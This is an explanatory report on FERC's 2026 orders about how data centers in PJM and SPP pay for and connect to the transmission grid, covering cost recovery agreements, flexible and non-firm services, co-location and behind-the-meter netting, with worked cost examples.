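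The contract includes a schedule of how many megawatts Aligned will use as the campus grows. Once the campus is operating, ComEd compares the transmission charges that Aligned or its supplier owed for the year with a minimum. The minimum is 80 percent of the transmission charges that would apply to 80 percent of the scheduled load at that year's rates. If the actual charges are lower, Aligned pays the difference, up to a cap.

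The two reductions lower the guarantee to 64 percent of the charges on the full schedule. In the illustrative zone, with 300 MW scheduled and 100 MW in use, this formula would cut the extra cost to existing customers by nearly half, from about $19.6 million a year to about $10.4 million. This estimate assumes that the owner credits the payment in the same year and that the cap does not apply.

Aligned must also maintain an irrevocable letter of credit throughout the contract term. If the bank declines to renew it and Aligned doesn't replace it, ComEd can draw the remaining amount and hold it as cash. But Aligned doesn't have to replenish the security after ComEd draws on it.

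If Aligned ends the contract early because it no longer wants the campus, it owes a termination fee that depends on the year. If it gives up part of its capacity after opening, it owes a proportional share of the fee. ComEd agreed to credit the termination fees and the annual shortfall payments to its transmission customers.

In return, as long as the campus keeps to its schedule, ComEd will argue to regulators that it should recover the cost of the upgrades through its general transmission rates. Aligned accepts the risk of underusing the grid, but if regulators agree with ComEd, it avoids a separate bill for the full cost of the upgrades.

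FERC has accepted similar contracts from PECO, the utility serving Philadelphia, and from AES Ohio. In one contract, AES Ohio promised that Amazon's payments would reduce the utility's federally regulated revenue requirement. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which represents utilities that depend on other companies' lines, cited that contract to FERC as an example of good protection, but argued that customers should not have to rely on transmission owners to offer such terms voluntarily.

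Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports five more such approvals for ComEd in March. It describes the required security as significant, reflecting the load's expected energy cost over an initial term that is often ten years. It also reports that Commissioner Chang doubted whether individually negotiated contracts would protect customers well enough.

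Her concern has a legal basis. FERC presumed that the Aligned contract was just and reasonable because two sophisticated companies had negotiated it freely. Under this doctrine, called *Mobile-Sierra* after two Supreme Court cases, FERC can override such terms only if they seriously harm the public interest. The households and businesses the contract is meant to protect took no part in the negotiations. Constellation asked FERC not to treat its acceptance as approval of the same terms elsewhere, and FERC confirmed that it was not prejudging any general rule.

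A standard agreement in the tariff would give other customers a chance to argue over the terms before FERC approved them. It would also prevent a utility from offering a weaker guarantee to draw a data center away from a neighboring utility.

### Publishing what the upgrades cost

FERC also provisionally found PJM's tariff unlawful because the public can't easily tell which upgrades serve large loads. PJM's website lists local projects with their status, cost and main purpose, but it may give the purpose only as "load growth", which could mean a data center or a new suburb.

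FERC described a single, searchable page on PJM's website where users could filter the data. PJM and the transmission owners would regularly update three kinds of information:

- the total large load proposed in PJM and in each pricing zone
- the network upgrades planned for each request, by type of equipment, such as a substation or a high-voltage line
- the estimated cost of those upgrades

The requirement would cover only upgrades that transmission owners plan locally. FERC reasoned that regional planning already involves an extra check. Order No. 1000, its 2011 rule on transmission planning, requires regional planners to consider whether another project would meet the need more efficiently or cheaply. Local projects don't have to pass that test. Other companies and regulators can comment on local projects before PJM adds them to the regional plan, but the transmission owner still plans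 them.

Data centers also contribute to the need for large regional lines. PJM publishes how it divides the cost of those lines among its zones, but a zone's share does not show how much of a line's cost is due to data centers.

The three items also describe plans and estimates. FERC didn't specifically ask PJM to publish each upgrade's final cost or whether the data center arrived, although it invited suggestions for other useful data. The Department of Energy asked for something similar in October in a separate case about generation. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or fail would help ensure that the customers responsible for new generation are charged for it. The same records could show when a transmission guarantee is due.

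Companies may object to publishing details of projects they have not announced. FERC told PJM to look for ways to protect confidential information without withholding the costs. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel had argued that consumers have a right to know which companies are requesting service, but FERC's list does not include customers' names.

State regulators would use the data when they divide a utility's transmission bill among its retail customers. If a commission could see that $30 million of the bill came from upgrades for data centers, it could assign that amount to a separate class of large customers. Without the data, the commission would probably apply its usual formula and charge households for part of the $30 million. It would still have to decide how to assign the cost of equipment that serves several purposes, such as a larger transformer that replaces one already due for retirement.

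### What a state tariff can't do

Many states already require large customers to make minimum payments under special retail tariffs. These tariffs protect the utility's other retail customers, but they may do little for neighboring utilities that use the same lines.

Suppose that city-owned utilities and cooperatives account for 1,000 of the illustrative zone's original 5,000 MW. When only 100 MW of the data center arrives, they bear a fifth of the increase, or about $3.9 million a year. The data center's own utility may collect a minimum payment under its state tariff and use it to lower its own customers' bills. But the transmission rate remains about $103,900 per MW, so the zone's other utilities get no relief. A cost recovery agreement lowers the rate itself, which helps every utility in the zone.

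Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, made this argument in its comments on the DOE proposal. The Kansas utility commission made a related argument about the state's tariff, which requires large loads to make minimum payments toward transmission. The commission said the tariff protects Kansas retail customers from costs caused by large loads in the state, but it cannot do so if planners elsewhere build regional lines for data centers that never open.

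The June orders would not fully solve the problem Kansas described. In the PJM order, FERC wrote that it did not intend to change or question the existing methods for dividing the cost of upgrades across a region. The minimum payment would reduce the revenue requirement of the transmission owner that signed the agreement. Customers in other zones would benefit only if they also paid part of that owner's costs.

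Maryland claims that PJM has unlawfully billed the state's households and businesses billions of dollars for upgrades that serve data centers in other states. Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs* reports that the June order could strengthen that claim, but that it was unclear whether the state could recover costs PJM had already allocated to it. Because FERC refused to reopen the regional methods in this case, Maryland will probably have to rely mainly on a separate complaint its consumer advocate has filed.

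### Should the data center pay the full cost?

In June 2026, FERC did not adopt DOE's proposal that large loads pay the full cost of their network upgrades. Under a cost recovery agreement, a data center that uses all the service its utility requested may owe nothing beyond ordinary transmission charges, even if its upgrades cost twice as much.

Power plant developers face stricter terms. Foley & Lardner notes that FERC's standard agreement lets transmission providers make them pay for upgrades up front, well before their plants operate. A data center is harder to charge this way because it is usually the utility's customer, not the grid operator's.

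Some utilities also want data centers to pay more. Nine days before the June orders, *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* (Howland, 2026) reported that FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, had proposed a method from the gas pipeline industry. FERC's general policy for new pipelines is that existing customers should not subsidize an expansion built for someone else.

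In July, the consumer advocates of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland and Ohio asked FERC to declare cost recovery agreements lawful only if the customer pays the full cost of the upgrades it needs, according to Utility Dive's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). In a separate filing, Pennsylvania's advocate argued that PJM's rules for dividing costs can shift them unfairly even when every data center pays its share under those rules.

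The four offices supported their argument with a hypothetical 200 MW data center that needs $232 million of upgrades. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel explained in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* that the upgrades would add $36 million to the first-year revenue requirement, of which other customers would pay $15 million, or 42 percent. The data center in this example arrives as planned, so a guarantee that covers only unused service would not help those customers.

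The hypothetical is good evidence that PJM's rules can shift costs to existing customers when all the expected demand arrives, but it does not show how often this happens. It assumes upgrades that cost $180,000 a year for each megawatt of new demand, of which the data center pays about $105,000. If the upgrades cost less than the ordinary rate, the same rules would benefit existing customers. Those customers' costs are also highest in the first year, because the yearly cost of a line normally falls as it depreciates. However, the advocates left out regional projects, which they say makes their figure too low.

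FERC acknowledged a duty to guard against such cost shifts, and the advocates argue that it therefore cannot legally leave in place rules that they believe guarantee one. FERC also cited court decisions that tie what customers pay to the costs they cause and the benefits they receive. In one of them, *Illinois Commerce Commission v. FERC* (2009), an appeals court sent back PJM's method of spreading the cost of new high-voltage lines because FERC had not shown that Midwestern utilities would benefit enough.

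FERC's best answer is probably that network upgrades also benefit other customers. A second line into a substation may make service more reliable for a whole town, and the next factory may use capacity that the data center paid for. Assigning the full cost to the data center can also overcharge it. If the data center in the original example paid the full $30 million a year for its upgrades plus the ordinary rate, that rate would fall to about $94,300 per MW, and the data center would be paying about $28 million a year toward lines that existed before it arrived. FERC would have to decide whether that $28 million was a fair contribution or a subsidy from the data center to other customers.

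The advocates also dispute how much the states can do. Some PJM zones cross state borders, and a state commission can't move a charge from its own utility to one in another state. They add that transmission owners and customers have challenged even the limited measures states have taken. In earlier comments on the DOE proposal, the Joint Consumer Advocates of Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois urged FERC to preserve state authority over dividing transmission costs. The two positions are compatible because a state can protect households from costs caused by their utility's other customers, but only FERC can change the bill the utility receives.

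In March, data center developers publicly promised to cover their own costs by signing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House promoted and later expanded. Under the pledge, new large loads are to "build, bring, or buy the new generation resources and electricity" they need, as quoted by the American Public Power Association. In the PJM order, FERC welcomed the pledge as a commitment to shield retail customers from higher prices.

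A public pledge gives a transmission owner no enforceable contract and no security to draw on if a developer fails. Rosner presented the cost recovery agreements as a way to make sure data centers honor their pledge. The terms a developer accepts can still fall short of it. The contract with Aligned guarantees 64 percent of the charges on the scheduled load and caps the annual shortfall payment.

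## Can a data center connect sooner by agreeing to limit its use of the grid?

A data center that can reduce its demand when the grid is strained may be able to connect before the transmission owner finishes the upgrades that firm service would require. In June 2026, FERC provisionally found PJM's tariff unlawful partly because PJM has no transmission service designed for such customers. FERC wants PJM to consider offering them three optional services. A utility could still request ordinary network service for a data center and wait for the upgrades.

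In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create these services, but only for loads located at power plants. It settled many of the rates and terms on June 18 in a companion to the show cause order, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). In the show cause order, FERC asked PJM to justify not extending the services to flexible large loads, which are not located at power plants but are willing and able to limit their grid use under certain conditions. The companion order is therefore the best guide to what PJM might offer them.

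### Why cutting demand can replace an upgrade

Planners test whether the grid can carry everyone's firm demand in its worst hours. A line that overloads in that test may have room to spare for most of the year. If a new customer agrees to draw less from the grid in those few hours, the line may no longer overload in the test, which would remove the need for a bigger one.

A data center can cut its demand for a few hours when the grid operator sees a problem coming and tells it to, or automatic equipment can cut the demand within seconds of a line failing. The automatic method makes more capacity available because the data center can use some of what operators would otherwise keep free in case of a failure, but the equipment has to work the first time.

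Under ordinary network service, a customer gets no credit for either method. A utility with network service can use the grid to serve its full load at any time, so PJM has to plan for the full load. FERC noted that this applies even to customers who choose to use the service only occasionally. A data center with a large battery can therefore trigger the same upgrades as one without.

Flexibility won't help at every site. If the local substation is too small to serve the data center even on a mild night, cutting demand on summer afternoons doesn't solve the problem.

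### The three services

Interim network service is a temporary, non-firm version of ordinary network service. While the transmission owner builds the upgrades, PJM would provide as much interim service as its studies show the grid can reliably carry. Once the upgrades are complete, the customer converts automatically to firm service. Until then, PJM could cut the service if either transmission or generation runs short. The customer pays the full network rate, but FERC noted that it pays no generation capacity charges, which PJM uses to secure enough power plants to meet peak demand.

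With firm contract demand service, the customer chooses the maximum number of megawatts it may draw from the grid. Up to that limit, it has the same protection from cuts as a network customer, and PJM plans the grid and buys generating capacity to serve it. The customer pays for the full amount even if it uses less, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. FERC based the rate on the network rate in the same zone because the two services are similarly firm.

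Non-firm contract demand service uses whatever transmission capacity firm customers don't need. The customer reserves an amount for a period, and PJM can refuse the reservation or cut the service later. PJM buys no generating capacity for these customers. The transmission owners wanted to be able to charge as much as they do for firm service, but FERC told them to propose a lower maximum rate or discounts.

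PJM would cut interim and non-firm contract demand service before any firm service and before turning to its Pre-Emergency Load Response Program, in which other customers reduce their use when PJM asks. FERC told PJM to specify which of its non-firm services it would cut first.

Customers would pay some charges on their full demand, no matter how little of it they draw from the grid. These charges cover regulation, which keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout. FERC reasoned that every connected load relies on both. Customers would also pay redispatch costs, which arise when PJM relieves a congested line by changing which power plants run.

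All three services require equipment that keeps the customer within its approved limit. PJM had wanted to exempt firm contract demand customers, but FERC refused. A customer may propose its own equipment, subject to review by PJM and the transmission owner, and must pay for the studies needed to design it. One option is a special protection scheme, which automatically disconnects or reduces load when it detects a particular problem on the grid. A customer that uses one also needs a separate backup scheme that can fully replace the first if it fails.

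### An example: 400 MW of demand and 250 MW of firm capacity

Suppose a developer plans a 400 MW data center at a site where the grid can firmly deliver 250 MW until the transmission owner finishes an upgrade. The network rate is $100,000 per MW a year, as in the earlier example of upgrade costs. The table shows what the data center could draw under each option, assuming PJM's studies allow it and PJM extends the services on the same terms.

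| Service | Firm supply before the upgrade | Most it could draw before the upgrade | Yearly transmission charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network service for 400 MW | None until the upgrade is finished | None until the upgrade is finished | $40 million once service begins |
| Interim network service for 400 MW | None | 400 MW | About $40 million |
| Firm contract demand of 250 MW | 250 MW | 250 MW | $25 million |
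| Firm contract demand of 250 MW plus non-firm of 150 MW | 250 MW | 400 MW | $25 million plus less than $15 million |
| Non-firm contract demand of 400 MW | None | 400 MW | Less than $40 million |

Interim service would expose the whole data center to cuts, including the 250 MW that the grid could deliver firmly. FERC does not let a customer combine ordinary network service with any of the new services, so the utility could not take 250 MW as network service and the rest as interim service.

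A data center could combine firm and non-firm contract demand. PJM wanted to require separate cables for the two, but FERC found that PJM had not justified this. A control system could instead treat the first 250 MW on a shared cable as firm and anything above that as non-firm.

With this combination, the data center would have to be ready to reduce its draw from the grid by 150 MW whenever PJM refused or cut the non-firm part. It could use batteries or on-site generators, do less computing, or move work to another site. Covering a four-hour cut with batteries alone would take 600 megawatt-hours of storage. If the utility bought only the 250 MW of firm service, the data center would need another source for the remaining 150 MW all year or have to stay smaller.

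The combination suits a data center that can keep part of its load flexible indefinitely, because its 150 MW of non-firm service would stay non-firm even after someone upgraded the line. To make it firm, the utility would have to file a new request and wait for the study and any construction. Interim service is better for a developer that eventually wants 400 MW of firm supply and can tolerate cuts until then.

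The data center may not be able to make this choice itself. In the companion order, FERC wrote that a co-located load cannot force the Eligible Customer, usually its utility, to take a service it doesn't want. The same would probably be true for flexible large loads.

### How much sooner?

The services save time mainly by avoiding the wait for construction, and they may not shorten the study. FERC told PJM to study requests for firm contract demand in the same group process it uses for new network service requests. For non-firm contract demand, FERC pointed to the simpler check of available capacity that PJM uses for non-firm point-to-point service. It gave PJM more discretion over interim service and did not require detailed study procedures in the tariff.

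PJM also proposed to start all three services no earlier than June 1, 2029. It said it first had to include firm contract demand in its capacity auctions and change the software that schedules power plants to distinguish firm from non-firm loads. Vistra answered that a customer reserving zero megawatts has no service to cut, so PJM could serve it without new software.

FERC found that PJM had not supported the 2029 date and told it to consider starting sooner, especially with the two services for which it buys no generating capacity. The date matters a great deal for interim service because a developer whose upgrade will be finished in 2030 would gain at most 19 months if the service starts in June 2029.

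PJM and its transmission owners had until August 17, 2026, to file revised terms for co-located loads, and many details were unresolved when FERC issued the order, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

### SPP's seven-year service

SPP already has permission to offer a similar service to large loads that are not at power plants. On June 5, 2026, FERC accepted SPP's conditional high impact large load service (CHILLS). SPP delivers power to these customers only when transmission capacity is available, and it can curtail or interrupt the service. SPP says CHILLS lets a large load come online before the full transmission build-out.

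A customer can take CHILLS for at most seven years. FERC says the limit is meant to push the customer to arrange firm service. PJM's interim service would have no fixed time limit and would last until the upgrades are finished.

A utility can use CHILLS while it waits for transmission lines and also while it arranges generation. SPP requires transmission customers to have enough generating resources to serve their load, and connecting those resources often requires upgrades that take years, Utility Dive reports. In PJM, by contrast, interim service would end once the lines were ready, even if the region was still short of power plants.

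In SPP, the data center in the example could probably take firm service for 250 MW and CHILLS for the other 150 MW, if its utility had enough generation for the firm 250 MW. If the utility had not secured firm service for the other 150 MW after seven years, the data center would be limited to 250 MW from the grid.

### How flexible are data centers?

Many companies told FERC that some large loads can adjust their use quickly and verifiably. The published evidence is more limited than that suggests.

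*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much new demand 22 U.S. grid regions could serve without exceeding their existing seasonal peaks. The regions account for about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. The researchers added a constant new load to hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and cut that load whenever the total would have exceeded the seasonal peak. They found room for about 76 GW if the new loads used 0.25 percent less energy over the year, and about 126 GW if they used 1 percent less. In the 0.25 percent case, the cuts occurred in about 85 hours a year on average, and most were partial.

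These results show that existing power plants have a lot of unused capacity outside peak hours. The researchers did not model the limits of transmission lines, so the results don't show whether a data center could connect at a particular site. A local line may also be under strain at different times from the region as a whole.

A field test in Phoenix offers some evidence that data centers can reduce their power use by adjusting their computing work. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) used software to slow or pause jobs on a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center. They cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand and still met the performance limits set for the jobs. Emerald AI, which developed the software, has a commercial interest in the result.

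A 400 MW campus would have far more chips than the test cluster. Even if the same method worked at that scale, a 25 percent cut would free only 100 MW, so the data center in the example would still need batteries or generators for the remaining 50 MW. Results would also depend on the type of computing, because an operator can often pause a training run, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's answer will notice a delay.

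Factories may find it harder than data centers to limit their use of the grid. A group of industrial customers told FERC that many traditional large loads cannot shut off immediately if their on-site generation fails.

### What an interruption costs

AI chips are expensive, so their owners want to run them all the time. Suppose the computing equipment costs $25 million per MW and its owner writes it off over five years. Each idle megawatt would then cost the owner about $570 an hour. If PJM cut 150 MW for 44 hours a year, or half a percent of the time, the loss would be about $3.8 million a year.

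By the same measure, delaying that 150 MW by a year would cost about $750 million, although a developer could reduce the loss by buying the chips later. On these assumptions, a data center should accept much more frequent cuts if they let it open a year earlier. However, an abrupt cut could cost more than the idle time if it destroyed unfinished work.

Data centers could avoid idling the chips by running their backup generators. But many of these are diesel engines whose emergency-use air permits limit how long they can run when the grid is still working. An order to reduce demand because a line is congested may not count as an emergency under the permit. A developer that plans to rely on generators may need a different permit or cleaner equipment, and either can take time.

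The bigger obstacle for investors may be that nobody knows how often PJM would make the cuts. Two clean-energy trade groups, Advanced Energy United and the Solar Energy Industries Association, asked for estimates based on past grid conditions in each zone. They argued that without these estimates, customers would default to ordinary network service. FERC did not require PJM to put the triggers for cuts in its tariff, because it wanted PJM to have flexibility in emergencies. It did order an annual public report on the new services, though the first customers would have to decide before there was any history to report. FERC suggested that the report include how often, and by how much, PJM had cut the services in each zone.

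### Can PJM rely on the cuts?

If planners leave out an upgrade because a data center has promised to reduce its demand, the data center has to keep the promise. PJM argued that many customers, if not most, could choose to pay a fine rather than reduce their use.

The penalties FERC approved suggest that PJM's argument has merit. A customer that exceeds its limit pays an hourly charge of twice the firm contract demand rate, multiplied by the number of five-minute intervals in which it went over. In the example, exceeding the limit by 150 MW for a full hour would cost about $41,000, while leaving 150 MW of chips idle would cost about $86,000. The first violation would therefore be cheaper than compliance, although the charges increase if the customer exceeds its limit again within the same day, week, month or year.

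FERC agreed that fines were not enough, and added penalties that affect the service itself:

- If a customer fails to follow an order to reduce demand for a second time, PJM terminates its service agreement for that load.
- If the control equipment malfunctions once, PJM suspends service for up to 120 days while it investigates. After a second malfunction, it terminates the agreement.

A customer that loses its agreement can still take ordinary network service, but only after the necessary upgrades are complete. A data center that had connected years early could therefore lose its grid supply for years. PJM had wanted to disqualify customers after a single failure to obey an order, but FERC considered this too strict. Constellation preferred SPP's approach, which has financial penalties for exceeding the reserved amount but no suspension or termination.

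Even when the equipment works, disconnecting a large load abruptly and without coordination can cause further failures on the grid, PJM warned. Reducing the load gradually before a line reaches its limit is safer, but this is possible only if PJM foresees the problem.

### The dispute over non-firm service

PJM's transmission owners told FERC it was unclear whether non-firm customers would require fewer upgrades. PJM's independent market monitor argued that PJM would have to plan as if all non-firm customers were already network customers, because they could convert to network service later and new lines take so long to build. If PJM did plan that way, it would build much the same upgrades, and flexibility would save little.

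The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which buys transmission service in PJM, raised a similar objection. It feared that data centers in areas with spare capacity would get "the best of both worlds": cheap service that PJM seldom cut, and the option to switch to firm service if cuts became frequent. FERC replied that data centers wanting to switch would have to go through a study and wait for any upgrades, like any other customer.

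That answer is sound as long as PJM enforces the wait. It may be hard to keep cutting power to a data center that has operated for years, particularly if local officials depend on its taxes. Planners may expect PJM to be pressured to build the line anyway.

The cooperative also called the lower rate a subsidy. FERC disagreed, reasoning that non-firm customers get an inferior service and that their payments reduce what firm customers owe for existing lines. FERC wrote that the discount was "exactly the point", because it would draw flexible customers to places where the grid has spare capacity.

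PJM objected that non-firm service would push more lines close to their limits and leave operators less room to handle surprises. FERC called this speculative but told PJM it could hold back more capacity as a safety margin, which would leave less non-firm service to sell. FERC also acknowledged that PJM might have to cut the service frequently if many customers moved to it, so the first flexible data center in an area may get much better service than the tenth.

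## How would a data center connect together with a power plant beside or near it?

A developer can also reduce a data center's demands on the grid by building it next to a power plant, so that little or none of its electricity crosses public lines. FERC has been working on rules for shared sites in PJM since February 2025. In the June 2026 show cause order, it asked PJM to consider faster connections for plants that commit to serving a large load on or near the same site.

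### Three layouts

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW data center and a 300 MW gas plant to supply it. The developer could arrange them in three ways:

- Co-located load: The data center's cables run to the plant's own switchyard, on the plant's side of the point where it joins the grid. The plant and the data center share that one connection.
- Behind-the-meter generation: The plant stands on the data center's side of the utility's meter. The grid connection belongs to the data center, and the plant reduces how much power the site draws through it.
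- Electrically proximate load: The plant and the data center each have their own connection, at the same substation or at substations close together. The plant's power crosses the public lines between them.

Co-location differs from behind-the-meter generation mainly in the plant's legal position, though the two can look identical from the outside. A co-located plant has an agreement to connect to the grid as a generator, so it can sell its surplus on the wholesale market. Under PJM's tariff, output does not count as behind-the-meter generation if the owner sells it into PJM's energy market or commits it as generating capacity for the region.

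The layout affects both the studies and the bill:

| Arrangement | Public lines the plant's power uses | If the plant fails | Demand on which PJM bases transmission charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-located load | None | The site can draw up to 300 MW from the grid, unless controls prevent it | Full demand, or the limit under a limited-use service |
| Behind-the-meter generation | None | The same | Full demand minus up to 50 MW, or the limit under a limited-use service |
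| Electrically proximate load | Only those between the plant and the data center | The data center draws up to 300 MW from more distant plants | Full demand, as for an ordinary load |

Most of the disputes are about what happens when the plant fails. If the data center expects to draw power from the grid instead, planners have to provide lines and power plants for 300 MW, even if the data center needs them for only a few days a year. They don't have to provide this capacity if the data center shuts down along with its plant.

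### The PJM co-location case

The case began on February 20, 2025, when FERC ordered PJM to justify its treatment of co-located loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). PJM had published guidance on co-location in 2024 but later withdrew it, and transmission owners were following different practices.

At the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, the utility PPL signed an agreement under which a co-located load would not count as network load, on the understanding that it would never draw power from the grid. Constellation, which wanted to put data centers at its own plants, complained that Exelon's utilities were holding up the work until someone arranged transmission or distribution service. Exelon said any delay was Constellation's fault for trying to bypass retail service rules in Illinois.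 FERC didn't need to decide who was right, because the dispute was evidence that companies had no common understanding of the rules.

On December 18, 2025, FERC made a final finding that PJM's tariff was unlawful. The tariff lacked clear terms for plants that serve co-located loads and for the utilities that buy transmission service on those loads' behalf. Besides ordering the three limited-use services described earlier, FERC required these changes for the power plants:

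- A plant owner must name the Eligible Customer that will take transmission service for the data center. That customer needs to take service even if the data center will draw 0 MW from the grid.
- An owner that switches an existing plant to serving a data center must pay for any network upgrades the switch requires.
- A new plant may request a connection smaller than its full output. A 300 MW plant beside a 200 MW data center could ask for 100 MW, for example.
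- A new plant may use shortcuts that PJM already offers. It can request provisional service or spare capacity in an existing plant's connection, and PJM can speed up its study if it needs no upgrades and no further analysis.

In April 2026, FERC accepted the terms for new plants in PJM's first attempt to comply but rejected part of PJM's definition of a co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). PJM had drawn the boundary where ownership of the equipment changes, instead of where the plant connects to the grid. According to Van Ness Feldman, FERC was concerned that a transmission owner could cause delays by withholding agreement on where its ownership began. FERC gave PJM 30 days to restore the original definition.

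On June 18, FERC upheld its main findings against objections from Exelon and FirstEnergy, whose utilities own much of PJM's network. The companies argued that the existing tariff worked, noting that Talen Energy had changed its arrangement at Susquehanna so that the load would take ordinary network service. FERC answered that one project's move away from co-location did not show that the rules for it were clear, and might show the opposite. PJM itself had told FERC that its tariff did not contemplate such arrangements.

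FERC also restated that state law determines which plants may serve a co-located load. If a plant sells its power to a retail supplier, which then resells it to the data center, only FERC regulates the first sale.

Constellation wanted FERC to go further. It said some utilities had asked state commissions to let them refuse retail service unless a data center provided security based on the cost of full network service. That requirement could discourage a developer from using a cheaper, limited service. FERC treated those retail contracts as outside the case, but repeated that the Eligible Customer must be free to choose among the services.

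### How much a customer's own generation can reduce its bill

PJM has long let a utility subtract, or "net", the output of a customer's own generator from the demand on which the utility pays transmission charges. PJM said it had designed this rule for "substantially smaller loads (like a warehouse with solar panels)". The rule set no limit on how much demand a customer's generator could offset.

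A 300 MW data center with its own 300 MW plant could therefore have owed no network charges if the plant ran at full output when PJM measured peak demand. PJM would still have had to supply all 300 MW if the plant broke down, although it had planned no lines and bought no generating capacity for that demand. In December, FERC found the rule unlawful because it could threaten reliability and shift costs to other customers, and told PJM to propose a limit.

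PJM proposed a limit of 50 MW, which FERC accepted in June. But PJM wanted to apply the limit to the generator's size and bar customers above it from netting at all. FERC rejected this as contrary to its December order. It reasoned that a site using its own generation to serve 50.1 MW of demand affects the grid almost exactly as much as one serving 50 MW, so letting only the smaller site net would be unduly discriminatory. Every site may now net up to 50 MW of demand.

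At the $100,000 per MW used in earlier examples, the data center's utility would pay as follows for ordinary network service:

| Rule | Demand PJM charges for | Yearly network charge |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0 MW | None |
| PJM's proposal | 300 MW | $30 million |
| FERC's June decision | 250 MW | $25 million |

The parties disagreed about the size of the limit. Constellation thought 50 MW was too high and objected that customers with behind-the-meter generation would get a discount that co-located loads could not. Industrial customers and Amtrak wanted at least 200 MW. Amtrak generates more than 50 MW for its Northeast Corridor, whose southern part uses 25-hertz power instead of the grid's 60-hertz power. The chemical company Eastman has 194 MW of generation at its Kingsport plant and said it could not draw that much from the grid. FERC preferred the lower limit because PJM would then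 plan for more of the demand it might suddenly have to serve.

Eastman's argument is stronger than that answer suggests, because planning for a site's full demand wastes money if the site physically can't draw that much power. FERC dealt with the problem in two other ways. It exempted certain cogeneration plants, which produce both electricity and useful heat, if the owner can show that the factory's demand falls when its generator fails. It also reversed part of its December order so that loads with behind-the-meter generation can use the three limited-use services. A site could then pay for only the amount it might take, but would have to install controls to enforce that limit.

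FERC also excluded emergency backup generators from the 50 MW limit if they can run only when conditions threaten the grid. The December order gave existing customers a three-year transition and let those with existing behind-the-meter contracts keep netting until the current term ends.

### Why the PJM show cause order omits co-located loads

If FERC had included co-located loads in the show cause order, PJM would have had to defend terms that FERC had already ordered it to change.

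Industrial customers had argued that offering limited-use services only to loads with generators was discriminatory. FERC dismissed this objection as premature and outside the scope of the co-location case, but added that the two groups differ. It said a load with a plant regularly gets some or all of its power without using the grid, while a flexible load without one generally takes all its power from the grid and changes only how much it takes and when. On the same day, however, FERC questioned whether PJM's tariff could remain lawful without these services for flexible loads, so the industrial customers may still get what they asked for. This doesn't contradict the dismissal, because FERC based its question on the cost of unnecessary upgrades, not on discrimination.

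The omission covers only the transmission service that co-located loads take. The show cause order does address how power plants connect if they serve either a nearby large load or a co-located load of at least 50 MW.

### Studying the plant and the data center together

Planners ordinarily study a new power plant and a new data center separately. If each is 300 MW, they check whether the grid can carry 300 MW from the plant to other customers, and whether it can bring 300 MW to the data center from other plants. Either study may lead to upgrades. But if the two are close together and the plant generates as much power as the data center uses, very little power leaves the area, so planners need to check only the local lines.

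Eolian, an energy project developer, told FERC that in PJM's separate studies, the model left out demand that planners could reasonably expect nearby. The study then assigned one project such expensive upgrades that the developer canceled it, though Eolian believed the project could have served the growing demand. This is one company's account of one project, but a joint study is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

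In the show cause order, FERC provisionally found PJM's tariff unlawful because it offers no connection process or service designed for a plant whose owner commits to limiting its output in this way. FERC suggested treating a large load as "electrically proximate" to a plant if the two would affect the grid as though they were at the same substation, apart from the effects on the lines between them. It gave a distance of no more than two substations as an example, but said PJM's network might need a tighter limit.

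The plant's supply and the data center's demand offset each other only while both are running. If the data center suddenly switched to its batteries, as many did in Virginia in 2024 and 2026, the plant's output would flow into the wider grid until the plant slowed down. If the plant failed, the data center would draw the same amount of power from the grid. Planners therefore still have to consider the sudden loss of either one.

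### SPP's model

SPP already uses this idea in its High Impact Large Load Generation Assessment (HILLGA). FERC approved it in January 2026, together with SPP's faster study of large loads. Both new plants and additions to existing plants can use HILLGA.

The plant must connect no more than two substations away from the data center, or one if it connects to a 765-kilovolt line, the highest voltage in use in the United States. It can serve several large loads if the group involves no more than five substations.

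SPP also limits the plant's accredited capacity, which is the amount SPP counts on when it plans for peak demand. The limit is at least 125 percent of the load the data center requested, so for a 300 MW data center it would be at least 375 MW. Enchanted Rock, which supplies on-site generation, asked for 150 percent because data centers often install spare generators in case some fail. SPP replied that owners may build as many spares as they like, since it restricts only how much power they can send to the grid. Enchanted Rock then dropped its request.

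An owner can apply at any time. SPP has 15 days to check the application and 90 days to study it, and the parties then have 45 days to negotiate an agreement. The process should take 150 days in total, although missing data or a repeat study could add time. SPP's ordinary study process is designed to take 12 months. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the plant.

To discourage speculative applications, SPP requires more money than it does in its ordinary queue. For a 300 MW plant, the application fee, study deposit and security deposit total $2.67 million. The owner must also control the site and show early progress, such as a signed contract or an application for a land use permit. The owner has five years from signing the study agreement to start operating the plant.

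### What a 300 MW plant may inject when the load is 180 MW

SPP connects the plant quickly but restricts its right to inject power. In normal operation, the plant's output to the grid may not exceed the hourly forecast of the data center's demand.

Suppose a 300 MW plant serves a data center that has requested 300 MW but has not yet filled all its buildings. The data center is forecast to use 180 MW from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m., so SPP's market can use the plant for up to 180 MW during that hour. The other 120 MW stays idle, even if the price is high and other customers would buy it. If the forecast for the next hour is 250 MW, the limit rises to match. In an emergency, SPP's reliability coordinator can direct the plant to exceed the limit, up to its full 300 MW.

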